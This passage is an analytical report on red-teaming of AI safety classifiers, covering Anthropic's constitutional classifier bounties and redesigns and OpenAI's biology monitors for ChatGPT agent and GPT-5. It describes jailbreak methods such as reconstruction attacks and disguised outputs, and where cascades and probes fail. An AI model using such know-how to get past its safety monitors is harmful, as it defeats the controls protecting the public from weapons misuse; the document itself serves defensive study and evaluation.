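The seven-day limit also made the demo harder for attackers than a live service, which would have stayed open. All four full passes came on the last two days.

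### Zero in one test and one in the other

The private bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, and the demo produced one. The two tests had little else in common.

| | Private bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A different set, for chemical weapons |
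| Entry | By invitation | Open to the public |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Feedback | After each report, usually with one resubmission | Immediate |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, so it does not show that robustness declined. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the single universal jailbreak would have been equally likely to turn up in any of the roughly 6,700 hours of attack, which gives a 55% chance that it would turn up in the demo. Even if all four full passes counted as successes, there would be about a 9% chance that all of them would occur in the demo.

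The differences in the table further weaken the comparison. Immediate grading and open entry helped the demo's attackers, and having two fewer questions to answer probably did too. The choice of questions could have helped or hindered them.

The biggest difference may have been in the classifiers. The prototype's strictness probably helped it resist attack, but neither of Anthropic's accounts of the demo gives a false-positive rate for the demo's classifiers. To measure a change in robustness, Anthropic would have needed to set both systems to the same false-positive rate and have the same people attack them with the same questions, much as Redwood did with its injury classifiers.

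### The bounty becomes permanent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires stronger safeguards for models that could be more dangerous. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections.

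Constitutional classifiers were central to Opus 4's safeguards. They were smaller than the classifiers in the demo, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic warns that they might be less robust than the demo results implied, so the 33-hour minimum can't be taken as an estimate for Opus 4.

Earlier in May, Anthropic had invited researchers to attack the unreleased classifiers on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for rewards of up to $25,000. That programme was due to end on 18 May, four days before the launch, and its participants then moved to a new one on Opus 4. Participants in the pre-launch bounty and other red-teamers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them, though this does not mean it had already applied them.

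The new programme has no end date. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They try to get answers to a set of harmful biology questions, and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. The maximum had reached $45,000 by February 2026, according to the risk report, although the programme's own page listed $35,000 the following month.

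Anthropic can monitor these attempts and train on them. It reports an average of more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. It also says it generally runs a dedicated bounty on a new version of the classifiers before deploying any significant change. These bounties serve as red-team rounds, in addition to the continuous testing of the live classifiers.

Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has fixed. The agreement keeps criminals from learning attacks that work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a repair worked or how long it took.

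One stated aim of the bounty is to encourage people who come across universal jailbreaks on social media or forums to report them through a single legitimate channel. It is unclear whether they would be paid, because the programme offers money for "novel" jailbreaks, which might exclude those already posted online. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use, and mentions no reward.

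### How fast Anthropic promised to patch

The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm, but did not specify a number of days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a target of days to weeks, depending on how serious the threat is.

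In the deployment report, Anthropic expected that it could often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months. How quickly Anthropic acted would also depend on whether the jailbreak was public, how much useful detail it extracted, what the repair would cost and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

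From this, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. That much exposure is tolerable only if attackers need help over weeks or months, which Anthropic assumes, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case.

#### The retraining test

Anthropic tested quick retraining on about 16,000 prompts from the private bounty. It split them by date and had a language model write many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, a technique it calls jailbreak proliferation. It then trained a classifier on the variations, and the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

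Splitting the attacks by date makes this a better test than mixing old and new ones, because a developer can only train on past attacks. But both halves came from the same programme, and the people who wrote the later attacks were trying to beat the prototype. They could not adapt to the retrained classifier, so Anthropic could probably expect less than a twentyfold improvement against live attackers.

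The new classifier also flagged more harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably help.

#### Whether an unpatched jailbreak is useful

A jailbreak does less harm before it is patched if the answers it produces are poor. To test one that an expert red-teamer had found, Anthropic had 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight could only search the internet, another also had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak automatically.

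The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are small, but the clear result for the unguarded model suggests that the trial could detect a large benefit, though it could have missed a smaller one from the jailbreak. Early technical problems may also have held back the jailbreak group, although Anthropic gave it an extra day to compensate. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that others would help as little.

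### Which findings changed the classifiers

After the demo, Anthropic said it would use what it had learned in future versions. It did not identify any resulting change in its accounts from that May, and in the deployment report it instead cited the demo as evidence that the classifiers are hard to break. The demo may have influenced Anthropic's decision to adopt its exchange classifier, since disguised answers worked in the demo and were also among the attacks that led to that decision.

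The evidence is better for the bounty that began in May 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it had learned of from the bounty and other outside red-teaming except the most recent, which it was still working on. It had also changed the classifiers repeatedly to make them more robust and reduce their cost. But the public version of the report does not link any attack to a specific change. Some of the fixes may have been new training data, and others new rules or repairs to the surrounding software.

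Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. It had also found none for sale or in private forums, though it admits its investigators may have failed to get into the right ones. Jailbreaks reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. It gave no repair times, so outsiders cannot compare them with its estimate of one to ten days.

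A more serious lapse, unrelated to jailbreaks, came to light later. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

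Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its assessment of the risk from its models in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". The bounty could not have exposed this fault, because its participants attacked a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on.

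## Four versions of constitutional classifiers compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the fullest record of how Anthropic's classifiers changed between versions. It describes four systems, explains why the team moved from each to the next, and reports human red-teaming results for all four.

The oldest system uses separate input and output classifiers, as in the 2025 plan, but it is neither the prototype from the private bounty nor the redesign that followed. Its input classifier is a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a smaller model checks the answer as it streams. Anthropic trained both on synthetic data generated from a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

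### The gap between question and answer

Attackers got past this system by scattering a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, which the paper calls a reconstruction attack, or by having the model disguise its answer, which the paper calls output obfuscation.

Attackers could combine reconstruction with disguised answers, since reconstruction got a request past the input classifier but a plainly harmful answer would still have triggered the output classifier. Some disguises replaced sensitive words with harmless ones or used metaphors and riddles.

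Both attacks worked because neither classifier could connect the question with the answer. The exchange classifier that replaced these two classifiers first judges the user's message alone, as an input classifier would. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens along with everything that came before. The system stores and reuses its earlier computations, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

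Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help against reconstruction because the model often reassembles the request in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. It should also help against disguised answers because the question often reveals what the substituted words stand for.

Seeing the question should help a classifier less when the disguise does not depend on the question. Anyone can decode a standard encoding without knowing the question, so a classifier that sees only the output could have learned to catch it too. Even with the question, a small classifier may fail to decode text that the larger model it guards can write fluently.

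The team also tested how much these attacks damage a model's answers, but neither of the two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores used a disguise that depended on the question. The test therefore doesn't show how much answer quality an attacker would lose by using the kind of disguise that exchange classifiers are best suited to catch.

### The exchange classifier

The team found that its ordinary input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so it used that classifier without any special training. It dropped the output classifier, although it could have used both together.

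Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half an unguarded model's rubric score. Per query, that is a 2.1-fold reduction. (The paper's introduction gives 2.2, but its counts do not quite support that.)

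The reduction may not be due entirely to context, because the new system also used a larger model to check answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the smaller output classifier, which is why the new system cost about 50% more to run. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Separating the two effects would require red-teaming a Haiku-sized classifier that saw only the answers, and the paper reports no such test.

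The guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the 2025 work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible for attacks that the classifier blocks outright, but less certain for attacks like these, which work only if the model can assemble a scattered request and then keep up a disguise.

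### The two-stage cascade

The third system was meant to reduce the compute needed for exchange classification. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the small classifier flags a harmless exchange, Anthropic runs a second check that the user doesn't notice, so the small classifier can flag far more traffic than one that blocks users directly.

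The larger classifier only checks exchanges that the small one flags, so it cannot catch attacks that the small one misses. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. It set the larger classifier's threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

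1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or 77%, which matches the share in the paper. Any further saving would have to come mostly from the first stage.

Overall, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from the newer large classifier and its more efficient pipeline, which would have cut compute threefold without the cascade. Adding the two-stage cascade cut it further, by less than twofold.

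Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this system, using substantial effort and automated tools, but the count of five excludes them. The bounty's result therefore understates what people with more skill or better tools can achieve.

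### The probe

The fourth system, which the paper calls production-grade, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W*ᵀψₜ + *b*.

Here ψₜ holds every layer's activations at token *t*, *W* the weights, and *b* is a constant. As in the earlier output classifier, σ turns the raw score *z*ₜ into a probability of harm.

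The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

#### Smoothing the scores

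Activations are noisy, and a single odd token can produce a high score in the middle of a harmless answer. In training, the team therefore averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of *M* tokens:

z̄ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*, with *m* = *M*.

The probe worked best with a window of about 16 tokens. Much longer windows made it worse, presumably because they diluted real signs of harm along with the noise. In use, the system keeps a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

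#### Weighting the loss

The training data label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, so the probe faces the problem described earlier, where a harmless opening counts as harmful because of what comes after it. The team's solution is a softmax-weighted loss:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × *L*(*y*, σ(z̄ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

*L* is the cross-entropy penalty for a wrong prediction, and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The weights add up to 1, and nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how concentrated the weight is on those tokens.

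Suppose an exchange has 400 scored tokens. The probe gives 380 of them a smoothed score of −4 (almost certainly harmless) and the other 20 a score of +4 (almost certainly harmful). The loss depends on the correct label and on how training weights the tokens.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.82 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | 0.22 | 3.99 |

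With equal weights, the probe's loss on the harmful exchange is high because it scored the innocent part as innocent, and training would push those 380 scores up. With softmax weights, the loss is almost zero because the probe identified the harmful part. On the harmless exchange, the 20 false alarms add very little to the loss with equal weights but a great deal with softmax weights. Softmax weights therefore suit a system that streams its answers, where one false alarm is enough to cut off everything that follows.

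Each change improved the probe on its own, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the 2025 paper's method, which gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far. The probe used activations from every layer, and it got worse as the team gave it fewer layers.

#### Combining the probe with a classifier

With each detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe caught more of the recorded attacks than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as many as the one built on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which could be a serious drawback if it blocked users by itself.

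In the finished system, the probe reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

If the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the external classifier scores it at −2, the final score is 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% probability of harm. An attacker who completely fools the external classifier may therefore still fail.

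Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier therefore made a better pair than the two external classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. The team chose each pair's weights on the same data it used to test them, which slightly inflates the results. But equal weights did nearly as well for the pair with the probe, so this probably made little difference.

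Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The recorded attacks cannot establish this, since their writers were not trying to beat a probe. Live red-teaming of the finished system is better evidence. The probe's resistance to attack matters because an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold never reaches the other classifier.

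A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic needs a new one for each model it releases. Training is quick, though. The team found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to store and reload them, and could train several variants of the probe at once on the same activations.

### What the changes cost

The table gives the cost of each system's classifiers relative to the oldest system.

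| System | Guarded model | Classifiers | Traffic sent to second stage | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku for inputs, a smaller model for outputs | | 100 |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | | 150 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | Small internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Linear probe, then probe and Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

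The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Nearly all of that compute goes to running Haiku 4.5 on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes to it. The team measured that share in a shadow deployment, running the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month and recording its decisions without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

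The 3.5% figure is a share of the compute the old classifiers used, which was only a fraction of what the chatbot used. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The same external classifier would add a larger percentage if it guarded a model that needs less compute.

### How much the vulnerability counts can show

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 per thousand queries in the oldest system to 0.0051 in the newest. Cunningham and colleagues use this rate as their main measure because some systems were attacked much more than others. They don't report confidence intervals, which are needed because the counts are small.

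If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. An exact 95% interval then runs from the lowest to the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For the newest system's single vulnerability, the lower limit is the expected number μ at which finding one or more would have a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025.

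The upper limit is the expected number at which finding one or none would have a 2.5% chance:

e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57.

Dividing both by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028. The same method gives the other intervals.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
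| Exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

A rate of 0.015 lies inside all four intervals, so the counts are compatible with four equally robust systems. They are also compatible with a much larger improvement than Anthropic reports.

Intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so the systems should also be compared directly. If the oldest and newest were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the newest. For the exchange classifier, the corresponding chance of two or fewer is about 25%. There is almost no evidence that the production-grade system improves on the two-stage one, since a split at least as favourable to the newer system would happen by chance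 about half the time.

The evidence for improvement is stronger when the three exchange-based systems are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the underlying rate were the same, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur only about 4% of the time. Moving to exchange classification therefore likely helped, but the ranking of the three later systems is mostly guesswork.

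Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because vulnerabilities arrive in clusters. Attackers build on what has already worked, and one participant may submit several versions of the same idea.

A clear result would take much more red-teaming. If the newest system's true rate is 0.005 per thousand queries, it would take about 1.6 million queries, eight times the 198,000 it received, for its interval to fall wholly below the oldest system's. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the original queries, so the longer test would take about 14,000 hours at the same pace.

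#### Time to find a vulnerability

The systems can also be compared by how long vulnerabilities took to find, though participants reported their own hours. The four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one in the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours, and the only one in the production-grade system took 30.

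Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. Someone must therefore have broken the exchange classifier in less than 30 hours, so the 100-hour attack was not typical even of the two attacks on that system. A minimum also tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, because the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack, even if every attack is equally hard to find. The 30-hour minimum is therefore weak evidence that the newest system takes longer to break.

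### What else changed between rounds

These tests differed in more than their classifiers. Before red-teaming the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the reward money towards universal attacks. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and let them query the model without using credits. It kept these changes when red-teaming the production-grade system.

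The four tests therefore fall into two pairs, each with its own rules. Comparisons within a pair are the fairest, although the guarded model changed even within pairs. Comparisons across pairs could be wrong in either direction. Better information and larger rewards should have helped attackers, so the two-stage system may be more robust than it appears from its rate. But free queries could have made it look more robust than it is, because participants with no credits to save may send many more queries for each idea they try, which lowers the rate per query without making the system any harder to break.

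The production-grade system received about 114 queries per hour of effort, or nearly two a minute. That is fast for people writing each query by hand, so at least some participants were probably using scripts or sending many small variations. The team also excluded users if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, because they might have been using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it means a classifier's strictness partly determines which queries count.

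### Whether the classifiers trained on the attacks

None of the redesigns above depends on training the classifier on successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues say they trained the first two systems on synthetic data and the two-stage system with their standard pipeline. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the same data, using a larger classifier's scores as labels.

Some red-teamers' conversations were evidently used in training. The team tested the probe and the external classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from red-teamers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". This restriction would be unnecessary unless the team had trained on exchanges from other red-teamers. The paper does not specify how many of those exchanges the team used, which versions it trained on them, or whether it used them directly or had a model write variations on them, as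 in Anthropic's retraining test from May 2025.

The team also used red-team data to set the cascade's first threshold. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published record how much of any improvement came from learning from attackers rather than from better architecture or newer base models.

Splitting the data by attacker is a more demanding test than splitting it by message. If one person's attacks appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits. Vidgen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2020, when their hate-speech classifier did much worse on text from annotators it had not trained on.

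An attack counted as successful in this test only if the answer was harmful by the rubric and the classifier let all of it through. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The paper acknowledges that the true rate may be higher, because a classifier got full credit even for flagging an answer at its last token, when the user would already have read nearly all of it. The team also limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about requests scattered through very long documents, where reconstruction attacks are easiest to hide.

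### Later versions in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had extended the design of its constitutional classifiers to hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released that month, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a separate classifier that helps decide the suspicious cases. Anthropic kept its existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons alongside this system.

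The card describes attack data more explicitly than the January paper does. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules on hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. The 2025 redesign had dropped automated attacks from its training data, and Cunningham and colleagues had listed them as future work.

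Anthropic tested the result with an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could return to an earlier point whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards. The drop is too large to be noise, but Anthropic developed this attacker as part of improving the classifiers, and the card does not say whether its attacks went into the training data. If they did, the 5% may understate how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed, a problem the January paper guarded against by holding out whole attackers.

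In the accompanying bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts to get past nearly identical safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and none that worked on most tasks. Participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who had fewer such limits, made faster progress. These results cannot be compared directly with those for the four earlier systems because the tasks, subject and definition of success are all different.

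Anthropic also changed how its apps handle flagged requests. When Fable 5's new classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead of the user getting a refusal. This extends the reasoning behind the cascade, that a false alarm is tolerable if it inconveniences the user little. The change allowed Anthropic to flag a much wider range of requests. Fable 5 hands over most requests about biology and chemistry, whereas older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At launch, the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the production-grade system would have refused, because it counts sessions rather than requests and covers far more subjects.

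The next changes were mainly meant to reduce false alarms. According to thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said when it released the model in July that the classifiers would trigger 85% less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and updated hacking safeguards that block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. The hacking safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5 because Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

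## OpenAI's biology safeguards from ChatGPT agent onward

OpenAI has general moderation models for many kinds of harmful text, but it relies on a separate system to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), one of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, describes this system in detail. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code. It was the first release OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, meaning that it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could, but applied the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

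### A topic classifier and a policy monitor

Every conversation first goes through a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a written taxonomy to determine whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

The top level of the taxonomy covers weapons assistance that is unlikely to have a legitimate use. The next level, "high risk dual use biology", covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine. General scientific explanations fall into the lowest level. Blocking a vaccine researcher can therefore be correct under the policy, so a false-positive rate based on the policy would not include such a block.

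Anthropic's cascade also sends some exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute, but its first stage checks for signs of harm, while OpenAI's checks only the subject. OpenAI tested its two tiers on different material.

| Tier | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Similar to ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

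About a quarter of what the topic classifier passes on is not biology. This wastes some computing power but need not inconvenience anyone, because the second-tier reasoning monitor can still let the conversation through. The 4% of biology content that the classifier misses is a bigger problem because it never reaches the monitor. An attacker who disguises the subject could probably get past the classifier more than 4% of the time.

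The reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous case in six, and more than a third of its flags were wrong. It would probably catch a larger share of dangerous content in ordinary traffic, where fewer cases are borderline. But a larger share of its flags could also be wrong there, because dangerous requests are rare.

These figures do not reveal the false-positive rate, which also depends on the share π of test cases that were dangerous:

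false-positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) / precision] × [π / (1 − π)].

The card does not give the share of cases that were dangerous. The monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the other cases if half were dangerous, or 11% if a fifth were. Neither figure would apply to everyday biology questions.

Some of the test cases were jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the new version's recall partly measures how well OpenAI fixed those failures. A separate result for those cases would have been much more informative, but OpenAI did not report one.

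### The attacks on ChatGPT agent

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a pre-release version of the agent that had early versions of the monitors. They submitted 179 reports, including 110 that they considered unsafe. Sixteen of the reports scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The card does not give the number in each group, so the number of real failures is unknown. The red-teamers also reported 25 cases where the agent was needlessly cautious about safe biology.

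OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) the policy text and the monitors' written reasoning, an advantage over ordinary attackers. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks. Testing began on o3, an older model with earlier safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing, so the system card contains no results from new attacks on the repaired version. The card also doesn't include the number of attacks found in each round. A falling number would have been some evidence that the repairs were working.

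The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, but the card reports no separate findings from its safeguard testing. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some safeguard layers but not all. It considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested similarly. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

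OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people with no background in biology. Participants answered questions about making two biological agents, once with ordinary internet resources and once with ChatGPT agent. They averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. The results make a large benefit unlikely for people like these, who were not expert jailbreakers. A smaller benefit is still possible, because OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect.

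OpenAI also bans accounts as part of its defence. When it ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, the system referred every active red-teamer to human reviewers, who banned the accounts. This result is encouraging, but someone who attacks a chatbot all day is easier to spot than someone who spreads occasional questions across several accounts.

OpenAI's "rapid remediation" team monitors social media, bounty reports and production traffic for jailbreaks discovered after launch. The team checks that an attack is reproducible and that the monitors missed it, then patches the system, updates the policy or has the model retrained. The card gives no target time for repairs, whereas Anthropic estimated one to ten days for many of its own.

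### GPT-5 and the same monitors

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with the same monitor models. OpenAI organised new attacks on the system but did not test the monitors' accuracy again, and the GPT-5 card repeats the figures from July.

Nineteen contractors with doctorates in biology attacked GPT-5 through the API for ten days, sharing their discoveries with each other. In about 380 hours of work, they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be useful for making a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three.

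On a platform run by Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the grading rubric had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. Attacks of the same type are likely to succeed or fail together, so the 58 blocked attacks are closer to six independent results than 58. That makes them weaker evidence than 58 independent results with no misses, which would be good evidence that the monitor missed fewer than about 5% of such attacks.

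In both cases, OpenAI reports what the monitor would have blocked, which is weaker evidence than a live test.

FAR.AI spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and found a possible way past the whole monitoring system, but the answers obtained that way were much worse. OpenAI was still working on some of the vulnerabilities and planned to strengthen the system after launch. CAISI again tested the safeguards, and the card again gives no separate result for its tests.

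UK AISI found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals without reducing the quality of its answers. The monitor flagged most of the resulting content, but one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card. GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT agent, so this testing is the closest either card comes to a new attack on the repaired system, though UK AISI worked with prototypes.

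OpenAI argues that anyone developing this jailbreak in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. This is plausible for whoever develops a jailbreak, but much less so for someone who copies a finished one.

### The private bounties

The ChatGPT agent card announces a biology bounty in which selected researchers look for a single jailbreak strategy that works on a series of steps. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) sets out the terms of a later programme. Participants had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. It might also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

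OpenAI invited some red-teamers and let others apply, with testing due to begin on 16 September 2025. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's announcement contains no results, and the agreement prevents participants from publishing their own.

OpenAI scheduled a similar bounty on GPT-5.5 from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The top prize was again $25,000, but Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* (2026) reports that the bounty had five questions instead of ten and covered only Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. These differences would make it hard to tell which model had better safeguards, even if OpenAI published both results. OpenAI posted another biology bounty page on 9 July 2026, the day it published the GPT-5.6 system card,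 according to a ConductAtlas record.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes general jailbreaks, so someone who finds one outside the private programmes can't expect a reward for reporting it there.

### The 2026 models

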